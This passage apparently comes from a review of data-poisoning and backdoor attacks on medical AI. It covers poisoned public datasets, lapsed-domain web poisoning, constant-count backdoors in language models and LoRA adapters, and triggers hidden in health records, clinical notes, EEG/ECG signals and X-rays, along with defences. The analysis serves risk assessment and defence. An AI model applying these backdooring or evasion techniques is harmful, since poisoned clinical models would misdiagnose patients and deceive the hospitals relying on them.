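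### Reposted copies

Kaggle and Hugging Face let users upload datasets, including copies of other people's. Whoever posts a copy can alter any file in it. Some owners forbid reposting, as the terms in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) do, but someone who signs such terms can still upload a copy.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined the ten most-cited datasets in each of three fields: medical images, ordinary images and text. They recorded where each dataset was first hosted and on what terms, looked for copies on other platforms, and used software to extract the documentation attached to the Kaggle and Hugging Face versions. They found vague licences, duplicates and missing metadata, and many datasets had no permanent identifier. Hugging Face offers uploaders a template for describing their data but does not require them to complete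 it. Among the medical hosting platforms the team discusses, only PhysioNet consistently collects detailed documentation.

The study measured documentation, not tampering, but its findings suggest that tampering would be hard to notice. Reposted medical datasets often keep only the images and diagnoses. Without patient identifiers, a developer may put scans of the same person in both the training and test sets, which makes a model look better than it is. It is also harder to see that a group of odd images came from one place if the hospital or scanner isn't named.

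An altered scan can spread from one dataset to others, and it can enter a training set several times if developers merge those datasets without removing duplicates. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans. For example, the liver scans in LiTS went into both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and the makers of AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later drew on both.

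The team found the duplicates with perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. They published the codes so that other developers can check their own scans against them. They also proposed a standard form for recording where each dataset came from and which duplicates its makers removed. Both measures help to trace a bad scan once somebody has identified it, but they cannot establish that the first copy was genuine.

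### Web pages that change after collection

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a web domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures from the same addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying $60 worth of lapsed domains. This attacker could read the published list but could not change it or the captions.

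The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and answered each one with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested the effect of altered pictures on a model that matches images to text. The test used a separate copy of the public dataset LAION-400M, so nobody else received the altered pictures. The attack replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, to make the model misidentify one chosen picture, and it succeeded 60% of the time. The training set contained no private data.

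Wikipedia has a related weakness because developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it, and a snapshot can preserve a false edit that an editor removes minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these levels.

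There are defences against both attacks. For each picture, a dataset maker can publish a cryptographic hash, a code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The downloading software then discards any picture whose hash does not match. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after the team contacted their maintainers, and the team added the check as an option in the most popular downloading tool.

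Requiring an exact match to the original also rejects images that changed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals, so this check would discard the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash much.

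For Wikipedia, the team recommended delaying each snapshot and applying moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Medical archives such as PhysioNet distribute files rather than links, so lapsed domains do not affect them directly. Altered pictures could still affect a clinical model if it starts from a general image model trained on them. Wikipedia is a more direct route, since the clinical language model GatorTron was trained on it.

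### Shared pretrained models

Anyone can upload a trained model to a public site such as Hugging Face. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall* that users routinely choose these models by their reported benchmark scores. A dishonest model builder can poison much or all of the training data, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Someone who tampers with a public dataset, however, usually has to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid alarming the people who train the model.

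Benchmark scores are a poor check for this kind of attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train to specialise a language model. A clean adapter and one with a fully working backdoor showed no meaningful difference on ordinary test data.

### Partner hospitals and insiders

In a joint project, staff at each hospital can alter the records it contributes. Partners that pool their files can inspect one another's data, but in federated learning the central team can only look for unusual changes to the model's weights. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past such defences. Honest errors can also get through, as faulty tumour outlines did in the glioblastoma project.

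In a single hospital, many people can add or change records as part of their normal work. Abtahi and colleagues name radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, none of whom would need access to the model's code. Hospitals check data mainly for wrong labels and technical faults. The team argues that carefully made false records would pass these checks, and that privacy law makes it harder to search for suspicious patterns across patients.

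Patients have a more limited way to alter records, through the symptoms they report. In one scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and give scripted medical histories. An automatic note-taking program writes these into the hospital's records, and the hospital later trains a model on them. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they say the scenario has no precedent and give it their lowest confidence rating.

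Outside criminals may be able to break into hospital systems. Chang and colleagues point to known flaws in hospital image archives and to old operating systems that many hospitals still run.

### What health-care workers consider feasible

Chang and colleagues asked 106 US health-care workers how feasible it would be for different people to "access, insert, or alter" training data on their own. The scale ran from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible).

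| Possible attacker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 |
| Provider of cloud machine-learning services | 4.92 |
| Health-care practitioner | 4.78 |
| Health-care organisation | 4.16 |
| Health-care researcher | 4.10 |
| Rival company | 3.56 |
| Patient | 2.19 |

The survey measures opinion, and nobody tested whether anyone could actually read or change the training data. About a quarter of the respondents were nurses and 12% were doctors, while only 0.9% were IT administrators, who might know more about access to training data. The question also combined reading data with changing it, so someone who thought a cloud provider could easily read the records, but not alter them unnoticed, might still have given a high score.

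The respondents rated researchers below practitioners, although Chang and colleagues suggest that researchers may be the best placed to do damage. One possible reason for the lower rating is that practitioners see who can edit a patient's record but rarely see how a public dataset is put together.

### Evidence from language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether clean data dilutes false data, so that a training set 20 times as large would need 20 times as many false documents. They trained language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight.

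The attacker could insert a fixed number of documents with any content but could not control the training. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The training text was general and included no private hospital data.

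The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The backdoor was about equally strong in the smallest and largest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

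In a 2026 follow-up, Pallakonda and colleagues tested a different kind of backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs. They also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750, so 250 is not a universal threshold. In the adapter tests, 23 were enough for a success rate above 90%. The number needed may barely change as a dataset grows, but it varies greatly with the model and with what the attacker wants it to do.

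Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether they survive the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one experiment, a backdoor's success rate slowly fell as they continued training the model on clean text. This could help a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on clean private notes. But the rate of decline depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through the earlier training, so a hospital cannot assume that its own notes would remove a backdoor.

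### When the share still matters

A trigger phrase rarely appears in clean text, so adding clean documents gives the model few examples that contradict the false ones. This may be why dilution had so little effect in these tests.

Attacks without a trigger are different, as the warfarin models show. Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that give the lowest average error over all the training records. If a hospital duplicated its entire training set, the number of false records would double but the fitted model would stay the same. If it duplicated only the genuine records, the false ones would have less influence. For this kind of model and attack, the effect therefore depends on the share of false records rather than on their number alone. The limit that Jagielski and colleagues proved for the TRIM defence also depends on the ratio of false to genuine records.

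An attack on one group of patients probably falls in between. If the group is distinct, adding thousands of records from other patients may do little to offset false labels within it. Adding genuine records from the group should help more, because they contradict the false ones.

### Does the rule extend to medical images?

Abtahi and colleagues apply the language-model finding to health care in general. They write that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise an image model, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. Their opening example is a radiology model that misses early lung cancers because an insider added 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million.

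The article cites thin evidence for images. Its summary table cites one study, *BadNets* from 2019, for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The table describes the data as standard collections of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets". For vision transformers, a newer type, it cites a paper from 2018, although researchers did not introduce these models until 2020. The table also refers to further studies in a supplement. The article bases its general rule that dataset size does not matter on work by Souly and colleagues, who tested no images.

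Abtahi and colleagues argue that 250 poisoned images are enough however much clean data there is, because a model usually goes through its training data three to five times and so sees poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total. But the model also sees every clean image three to five times, so counting only the poisoned images cannot show that the clean ones have no effect.

Other experiments, including Narcissus and the LAION-400M test, show that a small number of images can be enough. They used different attacks and models, so they cannot show whether the number needed stays constant.

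*CIS-BA* (2025) varied the poisoning rate for a model that finds objects in video. The attack success rate rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. But the researchers varied the rate by changing the number of poisoned images, so the number and the share rose together. A better test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed and add more clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text. Without such a test on medical scans, it remains a plausible guess that a backdoor in an image model takes a constant number of poisoned images, regardless of the size of the training set.

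### An example with 100,000 records

Suppose a hospital pools 80,000 private records with 20,000 public ones, and an attacker has altered 200 of the public records. The poisoning rate is 1% in the public data and 0.2% in the whole training set. If 1,000 of the 100,000 records show a rare disease and 100 of those were altered, the poisoning rate for that disease is 10%.

If the hospital added 400,000 more private records, none from patients with the disease, the overall poisoning rate would fall to 0.04%. The training set would still contain 200 altered records, and 10% of the rare-disease records would still be poisoned. If the results for text also hold here, the extra records would give little protection against a backdoor. They might not help much against false labels on the rare disease either.

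Whether poisoning 10% of a class is enough depends on the attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports results for two clean-label attacks at this rate. One succeeded 48% of the time and the other 2%. The researchers had to poison half the class to make both attacks strong enough for their main tests. Another attack, Narcissus, did better with only 0.5% of a class.

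Uneven classes may make an attack easier. *RPP* (2026) reports attack success rates above 95% on extremely unbalanced datasets at an overall poisoning rate of 0.3%. That is close to the 0.2% in the example, although other datasets could require more or fewer poisoned records.

The attacker's aim also determines which class of images to alter. A clean-label attack using the 100 rare-disease images would cause false alarms whenever the trigger appeared. To hide the disease, the attacker would have to alter images of healthy people. If the training set held 50,000 of those, 100 altered images would be only 0.2% of the class.

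If the hospital manually reviewed 50 records chosen at random from all 100,000, there would be about a 90% chance that none was altered. A random 50 from the rare-disease group would include five altered records on average, though a reviewer might not recognise them.

### Known incidents

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attacks, from a poisoned X-ray model to manipulated organ-transplant records, and report no real ones. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. A high rating would have required direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, often six months to more than a year, rest largely on expert judgement. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said the paper did not suggest that such attacks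 were already happening in health care.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on two of the web datasets they studied by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller that was showing advertisements.

Chang and colleagues mention a March 2026 news report about researchers who tricked a chatbot that prescribes medicines. The researchers used a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards, and did not change the training data.

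None of these works documents a real poisoning of a clinical model, but an attack could have gone unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if a poisoned model failed mainly on one group of patients, a hospital might attribute the errors to existing inequalities in care and not investigate further.

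## Backdoors in models of electronic health records

Most of the backdoor experiments described so far used photographs or general text. An electronic health record is mainly a table of measurements, test results and codes, with written notes alongside, and researchers have planted backdoors through both the tables and the notes. The three main studies all attacked models trained on MIMIC-III, the credentialed-access records from Boston, to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. None of the studies combined those records with private data from another hospital.

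In all three, the attacker could read the training records and change some of them, including their labels. Outsiders can't change PhysioNet's own files, so a real attacker would have to circulate an altered copy or offer a ready-made model for download.

### Why records are harder to alter unnoticed

A backdoor trigger is harder to hide in a patient record than in a photograph. A few odd pixels can pass for dust or a printing fault, but the measurements in a record have to agree with one another. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height, which should stay the same throughout a hospital stay, while blood pressure can rise and fall. If an attacker added random noise to every hourly value, the patient's recorded height would change from hour to hour.

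Some fields are categorical. For example, a score for how readily a patient opens their eyes takes only whole numbers, so a value of 2.7 would look like a mistake.

About 57% of the values in the team's MIMIC-III data were also missing, and the gaps follow clinical routine. Staff might weigh a patient once every two days but check the heart rate every hour. A record with a new weight every hour would look wrong even if each weight were believable.

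### A trigger that follows normal variation

Joe, Mehra and colleagues used 21,139 records, each with 17 variables measured over a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Twelve variables were continuous, such as temperature, and five were ordered categories, which the team treated as whole numbers.

To make a trigger, the researchers first calculated a covariance matrix for each of the 17 variables, a 48-by-48 table of how the variable's hourly values vary together across patients. They then used each matrix to draw one random series of 48 changes. Together, the 17 series form the trigger. Real heights barely change from hour to hour, so the series for height is almost flat, while the series for blood pressure drifts up and down more freely.

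The team measured the size of each series with the Mahalanobis distance, which judges a change against the variable's natural variation:

d(t) = √(tᵀ C⁻¹ t)

Here t is the series of changes and C is the covariance matrix. A small change in height adds more to the distance than the same percentage change in blood pressure. The team scaled t to a distance of at most 2. A random series with the variable's ordinary variation would have an average distance of about 6.9, so the trigger is small compared with the usual differences between patients.

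The attacker added the same trigger to every poisoned record but left empty cells empty. In the main experiment, the attacker chose records of patients who had survived and changed the label to death. The researchers then trained three types of model on the altered dataset: logistic regression, a simple neural network, and an LSTM, which processes the hourly data in order. The attacker did not know which model the victim would use or how the victim would fill the empty cells.

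With less than 5% of the records poisoned (at most about 1,000), the attack success rate averaged 97% across the three models. Performance on ordinary records stayed about the same. The opposite attack, which makes a dying patient look likely to survive, gave similar results. The LSTM was the hardest to attack, perhaps because its predictions depend mostly on the last few hours, so much of the trigger has little effect. A stronger trigger and more poisoned records brought its attack success rate to 100%.

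The main evidence that the trigger is hard to spot is that the altered tables look much like the originals. But a table plot may not show one of the trigger's weaknesses. The team drew the 17 series independently, so the trigger could raise systolic blood pressure while lowering diastolic pressure, although the two usually move together. The team also tried a version that accounted for links between variables, but it required estimating about 333,000 separate quantities, compared with about 20,000 for the simpler method, and the resulting triggers looked less natural.

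Inserting this trigger into a real patient's record by hand would be difficult, because a typical record has around 350 filled cells and the attacker would have to shift all of them by the right amounts. Malicious software on a monitor, or between the record system and the model, could do it easily because it only has to add fixed numbers. The team notes that even a medical device with little computing power could do this. But someone with that access could also falsify the readings directly or replace the model's answer. The backdoor would mainly help them change the prediction without making the readings look alarming.

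The five categories in this study all had a natural order, which made them easy to treat as numbers. Many hospital fields, such as the admitting ward, have no natural order. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) gave each category in such fields a number based on how common it is, from 0 for the most common to nearly 1 for the rarest. Their attacker searches for one set of changes that pushes records towards the chosen answer, then rounds each result to the nearest real category.

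At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets against models trained with Google's commercial AutoML service, which gave no warning. The datasets covered subjects such as income, bank marketing and card fraud, and none was medical.

### A trigger made of missing values

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values as the trigger. Their method depends on how developers prepare intensive-care data. Software first sorts the measurements into hourly rows, then fills each gap with the patient's previous value or, if there is none, a standard value. Because a gap can be informative, the software often also gives the model a second table, called a mask, which has a 1 for each measured cell and a 0 for each filled-in cell.

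The attacker chooses one mask as the trigger and edits a record to match it, deleting measurements where the trigger has a 0 and filling gaps with plausible values where it has a 1. The attacker then changes the record's label. The attacker doesn't need to know what blood pressures or heart rates are normal.

A random mask would look strange because real gaps follow clinical routine, so the team generated masks with a variational autoencoder. This neural network has an encoder that compresses each real mask into a short list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the mask from that list. Training reduces the rebuilding errors and makes the lists follow a normal distribution. The attacker can then draw a new list at random from that distribution, and the decoder turns it into a mask that resembles the real ones without copying any of them.

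The researchers again used MIMIC-III to predict deaths, with 17 variables over 48 hours. They tested four types of model and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker could read the data and replace up to 5% of the training records, but did not control training.

They measured the damage with the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many predicted deaths are real and how many real deaths the model finds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of patients who died, 0.115 in the test data. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the trigger lowered the score by as much as 0.45, and the poisoned models did worse than random guessing. Raising the rate to 5% made little difference. These scores describe a worst case, because every survivor, or every patient who died, carried the trigger in the tests.

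On ordinary records, the attack lowered the score by only about 0.01 on average. The exception was the attack that hid deaths at a poisoning rate of 5%, which made the models noticeably worse. Deaths made up 13.5% of the training records, so relabelling 5% of the records removed more than a third of the examples of death.

The missing-value trigger needed far fewer poisoned records than the 2021 trigger. For the regression model, poisoning 0.4% of records gave a 98% success rate, while the 2021 method needed 3%. The 2021 trigger can change only the cells that contain measurements, so it looks different in each record, whereas the missing-value mask is the same in every record.

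Every poisoned record in an experiment carries the same mask of missing values, which could also expose the attack. Joe and colleagues compared pairs of masks and found that generated masks were about as similar to real ones as real ones were to each other, so each poisoned record might look normal on its own. A search for repeated masks might still find these records, because two real patients are very unlikely to have identical gaps across all 816 cells.

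The team also tried to limit the attack to patients weighing over 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger worked on lighter patients too. They had to also add the trigger to some lighter patients' records, with the labels left correct, which taught the models to ignore it for that group. An attacker would therefore need to alter even more of the dataset to target only one group.

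An attacker would have to give the patient's record the same pattern of gaps before the model makes its prediction. Deleting a reading may attract less attention than changing one, since gaps are normal. Abtahi and colleagues also note that many hospital staff have routine access to the data. But the published tests used the complete pattern, which also requires adding values for measurements that nobody took, so a nurse could not reproduce it just by skipping a few readings.

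The team acknowledges that the attack may fail if the model doesn't use masks. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) describes a mortality model that receives masks along with the time since each measurement. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) instead excludes patients with too many gaps and estimates the remaining missing values statistically. Without a mask, a model might still pick up traces of the pattern from the filled-in values, but the trigger would probably be weaker.

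Missing data can also do harm without a backdoor. *Deception by Omission* (2023) introduced attacks that only remove values, for situations where someone would notice a false value but not a missing one. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024) reports that removing less than 20% of values could make a statistically significant factor appear insignificant. That result comes from datasets such as Californian house prices, not patient records.

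### Trigger words in clinical notes

Notes are easier to alter than tables because a stray word or abbreviation does not stand out. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) inserted short strings of letters, such as "mn" and "cf", into some MIMIC-III notes as triggers, changed the labels, and trained four language models to predict death in hospital. The training set covered 14,068 hospital visits, 1,852 of which ended in death.

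| Model | AUROC without backdoor | AUROC with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

Both AUROC columns are for notes without the trigger, so the backdoor did little damage to normal performance.

Lyu and colleagues poisoned the notes and also changed how they trained the model. Models of this type contain many attention heads, components that control how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. Besides training the model to predict deaths, the researchers trained some randomly chosen heads to concentrate on the trigger. Someone who only posts altered notes online cannot do this, because the hospital decides how to train its own model. The attack could work against a hospital that downloads a finished model or pays an outside company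 to train one.

It is unclear how well the poisoned notes would work alone, because the paper doesn't give the poisoning rate or a result without the extra training goal. In a later dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) reports that the extra goal made almost every attack tested on general text more successful. The 90% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for data poisoning alone.

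The attack on ClinicalBERT made dying patients look like survivors 90.3% of the time, but the model may have missed many of these deaths even without the trigger. Survivors made up 88.4% of the test patients, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean notes was 89.5%, hardly better than predicting survival for everybody. The reverse attack, which made survivors look likely to die, also succeeded 90.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a backdoor, because a model with about 89% accuracy cannot already have been predicting death for most survivors.

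Of the three attacks on MIMIC-III, this one has the trigger that is easiest to insert into a patient's record. Anyone who writes or edits a note could type the two letters, and they might also be copied in from a referral letter. "CF" is a common abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, so a real patient's notes could also contain the trigger by chance. If the clean training notes included enough such cases with correct labels, they might weaken the backdoor.

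### Triggers in heart and brain signals

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity and electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the brain's. Both usually contain some electrical interference, which can hide a trigger. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) proposed a trigger made of brief, regular pulses that resemble common interference. An attacker could add the pulses while the equipment is recording, without opening the patient's file.

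*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) shows that physical interference during measurement can add false beats to a heart recording. The classifier in the study reported about three to five extra abnormal heartbeats. This evasion attack targeted a normally trained model, so it does not demonstrate a backdoor, but a backdoor's trigger might enter a recording the same way.

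A simple fixed pattern doesn't always work well as a backdoor trigger in a signal. On ECG5000, a public heartbeat dataset, *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) reports attack success rates of about 55% for a fixed pattern and at least 99.5% for one generated by a neural network. Accuracy on clean data fell by about two percentage points with the generated trigger.

Newer work has removed other obstacles to these attacks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in brain technology, describes clean-label attacks that change only the frequencies in an EEG, so that the waves look the same to a person. It also describes using a signal-processing filter as a trigger. An attacker who had compromised the processing software could then activate the backdoor without touching the patient or the electrodes.

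Some attacks don't need the original training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built a substitute dataset from unrelated public signals and used it to plant a backdoor. But the attacker controls part of the model's training, so the method suits a dishonest model supplier better than someone who can only alter public data. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrated a backdoor that made an ECG model classify an abnormal rhythm as normal.

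According to *TimeGuard* (2026), most backdoor research on signals and other time series has been on attacks against models that classify whole recordings. Attacks on models that forecast future values are more recent.

### Training records from an unseen hospital

Suppose a hospital pools its own intensive-care records with a public dataset that makes up a fifth of the total. For the regression model, the missing-value attack needed a poisoning rate of 0.4%, which would mean altering 2% of the public records. The 2021 attack needed 3%, or 15% of the public records. These figures assume that an attack's success depends on the share of records that are poisoned. If it depends more on the number, as in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, private records would dilute the attack less.

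The private records would also differ from the public ones in their gaps. A hospital whose monitors save readings automatically has fewer gaps than one where nurses type them in. A mask that is typical in the Boston data might be unusual at the private hospital, which could make it easier both for the model to learn and for a reviewer to notice. The attacker replaces a patient's whole mask at the time of prediction, so the model would receive the same pattern at either hospital. But if the private hospital grouped its data into two-hour rows instead of hourly ones, this would blur the pattern. Neither study on MIMIC-III tables tested these possibilities.

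Two experiments by Tajalli and colleagues provide some evidence, although neither used medical data. In the first, the attacker had only 10% of the dataset. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the three largest datasets. On the smallest, which had about 11,000 records, it succeeded between 52% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. However, as in most earlier tests with surrogate data, the attacker's records came from the same source as the hidden ones.

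In the other experiment, the team changed the values in a quarter of the columns, for all the test records and a quarter of the training records, then retrained the models. This roughly imitates a change in population. In TabNet models, the backdoor's success rate fell from at least 97% to 19% on one dataset and 24% on another. In Saint models, it stayed above 91% on both. A difference between hospitals might therefore disable a backdoor in one model but hardly affect it in another.

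The closest test of an unseen population comes from EEG research. Brain signals vary a lot between people, so developers of brain-computer interfaces often train a model on other people's recordings before adapting it to a new user. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who offers poisoned recordings for download. The attacker can read and alter these recordings but has none from the new user. The tasks included recognising which hand a person was imagining moving, and all the data came from four research datasets.

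The attacker added faint pulses to 5% of the recordings and changed their labels. The attacker chose these recordings either at random or by selecting varied examples that a trial model classified confidently. The developer then rescaled each person's signals to make them statistically similar and trained a model on the downloaded signals. In a harder test for the attacker, the developer also retrained the whole model on clean, labelled recordings equal to 20% of the new user's data. The table gives average success rates over the four datasets.

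| Model | Random choice | Selected recordings | Random, after retraining | Selected, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 82.8% | 92.6% | 47.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepCNN | 68.1% | 89.0% | 18.1% | 43.7% |
| ShallowCNN | 27.0% | 61.9% | 4.7% | 37.6% |

The backdoor worked on people the attacker had never recorded. Retraining on clean data from the new user weakened it but did not reliably remove it, and the size of the effect varied widely. For EEGNet, the attack's success rate with one selection method fell from 94% to 21% on a dataset of responses to flashing images, but only from 99% to 91% on one of imagined hand movements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that retraining hides weak pulses more easily than strong ones. The amount of clean data may also matter, since 20% of one person's recordings was about 660 in the first dataset and only 29 in the second.

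Rescaling the signals did not stop the attack in these tests. But when the new user's task was partly different, the developer had to rescale each category separately, which probably distorted the trigger. The attack's average success rate then fell to 26% or less, even with 20% of the recordings poisoned. Hospitals also adjust data from different sources to make them comparable, and some of those adjustments might weaken a trigger by accident.

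The downloaded recordings and the new user's recordings in this study came from the same research dataset and were made with the same equipment and procedures. Recordings from two hospitals would probably differ more. However, a hospital that pools its records and does not finish by training on its own records would skip the retraining that weakened the backdoor in this study.

A released model can help an attacker even if nobody has poisoned it. *SW-ProxyCE* (August 2026) reported evasion attacks on private EEG models built from public ones. The attacker had the public model and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but could not query the private model or see its weights. Signals altered to fool the public model often fooled the private one too.

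## Backdoors in medical image models

A scan has far more room for a hidden trigger than a table of blood pressures does. Researchers have planted backdoors in medical image models by altering training images, tampering with ready-made models, and taking part in joint training as a dishonest partner. The experiments below all used public datasets and no private hospital images.

### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

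In the simplest case, a hospital pools its X-rays with a public collection in which someone has altered some images. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind of attack in *Explainability Matters*, though only on a public collection. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, labelled for 14 diseases. An X-ray can show several diseases, so the model gives a separate probability for each.

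The attacker could read the training set, alter images and change their labels, but knew nothing about how the victim would train the model. The trigger was a block of black pixels, one to four pixels wide. The attacker labeled each altered image as showing the chosen disease and none of the other 13. The team altered 40% of the training images and tried no other poisoning rate.

An attack counted as successful if the model gave the chosen disease a probability above a set threshold in a patient who didn't have it. With a block three pixels wide, the success rate was 99.9% at a threshold of 60% and 99.8% at a threshold of 90%. A single black pixel worked just as well. The AUROC on clean images was about 0.85, the same as for the control model without a backdoor.

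However, the control also scored 57% at the lower bar and 27% at the higher one, so the higher bar gives better evidence of a backdoor. The figures are the best from any pass through the training data; in the worst pass, the success rate at the higher bar was 67%.

The poisoning rate is the main reason not to apply these results directly to a hospital. If a fifth of a pooled training set is public, an attacker who altered every public image would poison only 20% of the set. The study shows that an X-ray model can learn a tiny trigger, but it does not establish how few altered images would be enough.

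An attacker who used the trigger sparingly could easily go unnoticed. The overall AUROC was still 0.85 when 0.1% of the test images carried the trigger, but it fell to 0.76 when 10% did.

Nwadike and colleagues suggested that explanation maps could help doctors spot the attack. They used Grad-CAM, which colours an image according to how strongly each area influenced the model's answer. On a clean X-ray, the map highlighted the lungs. When the team added the trigger to the same X-ray, the highlighted area moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger's black pixels were. A map from the middle of the network showed the trigger's position more precisely.

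The paper illustrates this with one X-ray, and the researchers already knew where to look. They didn't test a trigger placed where a disease would normally appear, and such a trigger might produce a map that looked reasonable.

### A trigger spread across the whole image

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces a trigger that has no particular location. It treats an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). FIBA blends some of the amplitudes of an everyday photograph's broadest waves into a medical image and leaves the medical image's phases unchanged. Because the phases carry most of the information about shapes, the result looks much like the original, with slight differences in shading.

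The FIBA backdoor attack is useful to an attacker when a model outlines a tumour instead of naming a disease. Such a model labels every pixel, and a patch or a warped image can disturb the match between pixels and labels. The FIBA paper tests the attack on three public datasets and compares it with a white patch.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Success with white patch | Success with FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
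| Classifying skin lesions | 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Outlining kidney tumours | 30% | 59.0% | 71.4% |
| Finding image faults in endoscopy | 20% | 10.5% | 16.6% |

The attack on kidney scans counted as successful if the model labelled tumour pixels as healthy kidney. The endoscopy attack mostly failed with either trigger. Accuracy on clean skin images fell by less than one percentage point.

At first, other everyday photographs blended in the same way also activated the skin model's backdoor, 83% of the time. The team reduced this to 7% by adding decoys to the training data. These were images blended with other photographs but labeled correctly. There were as many decoys as poisoned images, so the attacker had to alter about a fifth of the skin images in total. The researchers also set the mix of images in each training batch, which a dishonest contractor, one of the attackers they considered,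 is better placed to do than someone who can only post altered images online.

Grad-CAM's explanation maps revealed the white patch, but its maps for FIBA images looked similar to those from a clean model.

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain black edges, coloured patches or text, which a model may mistake for a trigger. The paper also describes a backdoor in which a secret trigger makes a QR code appear in the model's explanation map without changing the outline the model draws. This backdoor has a legitimate purpose, which is to let a model's owner prove that somebody has copied it. A hospital that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model therefore can't be sure that an attacker put it there.

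### How MedCLIP learns from X-rays and reports

Many developers now adapt a large public model to their own images, so an attacker can tamper with the model before the hospital uses it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained one such model, MedCLIP, on chest X-rays and radiology reports. Its image encoder turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence. Training makes the lists similar when the image and text match and different when they don't. Without further training, the model can then classify a new X-ray by comparing it with sentences describing each possible disease and picking the closest.

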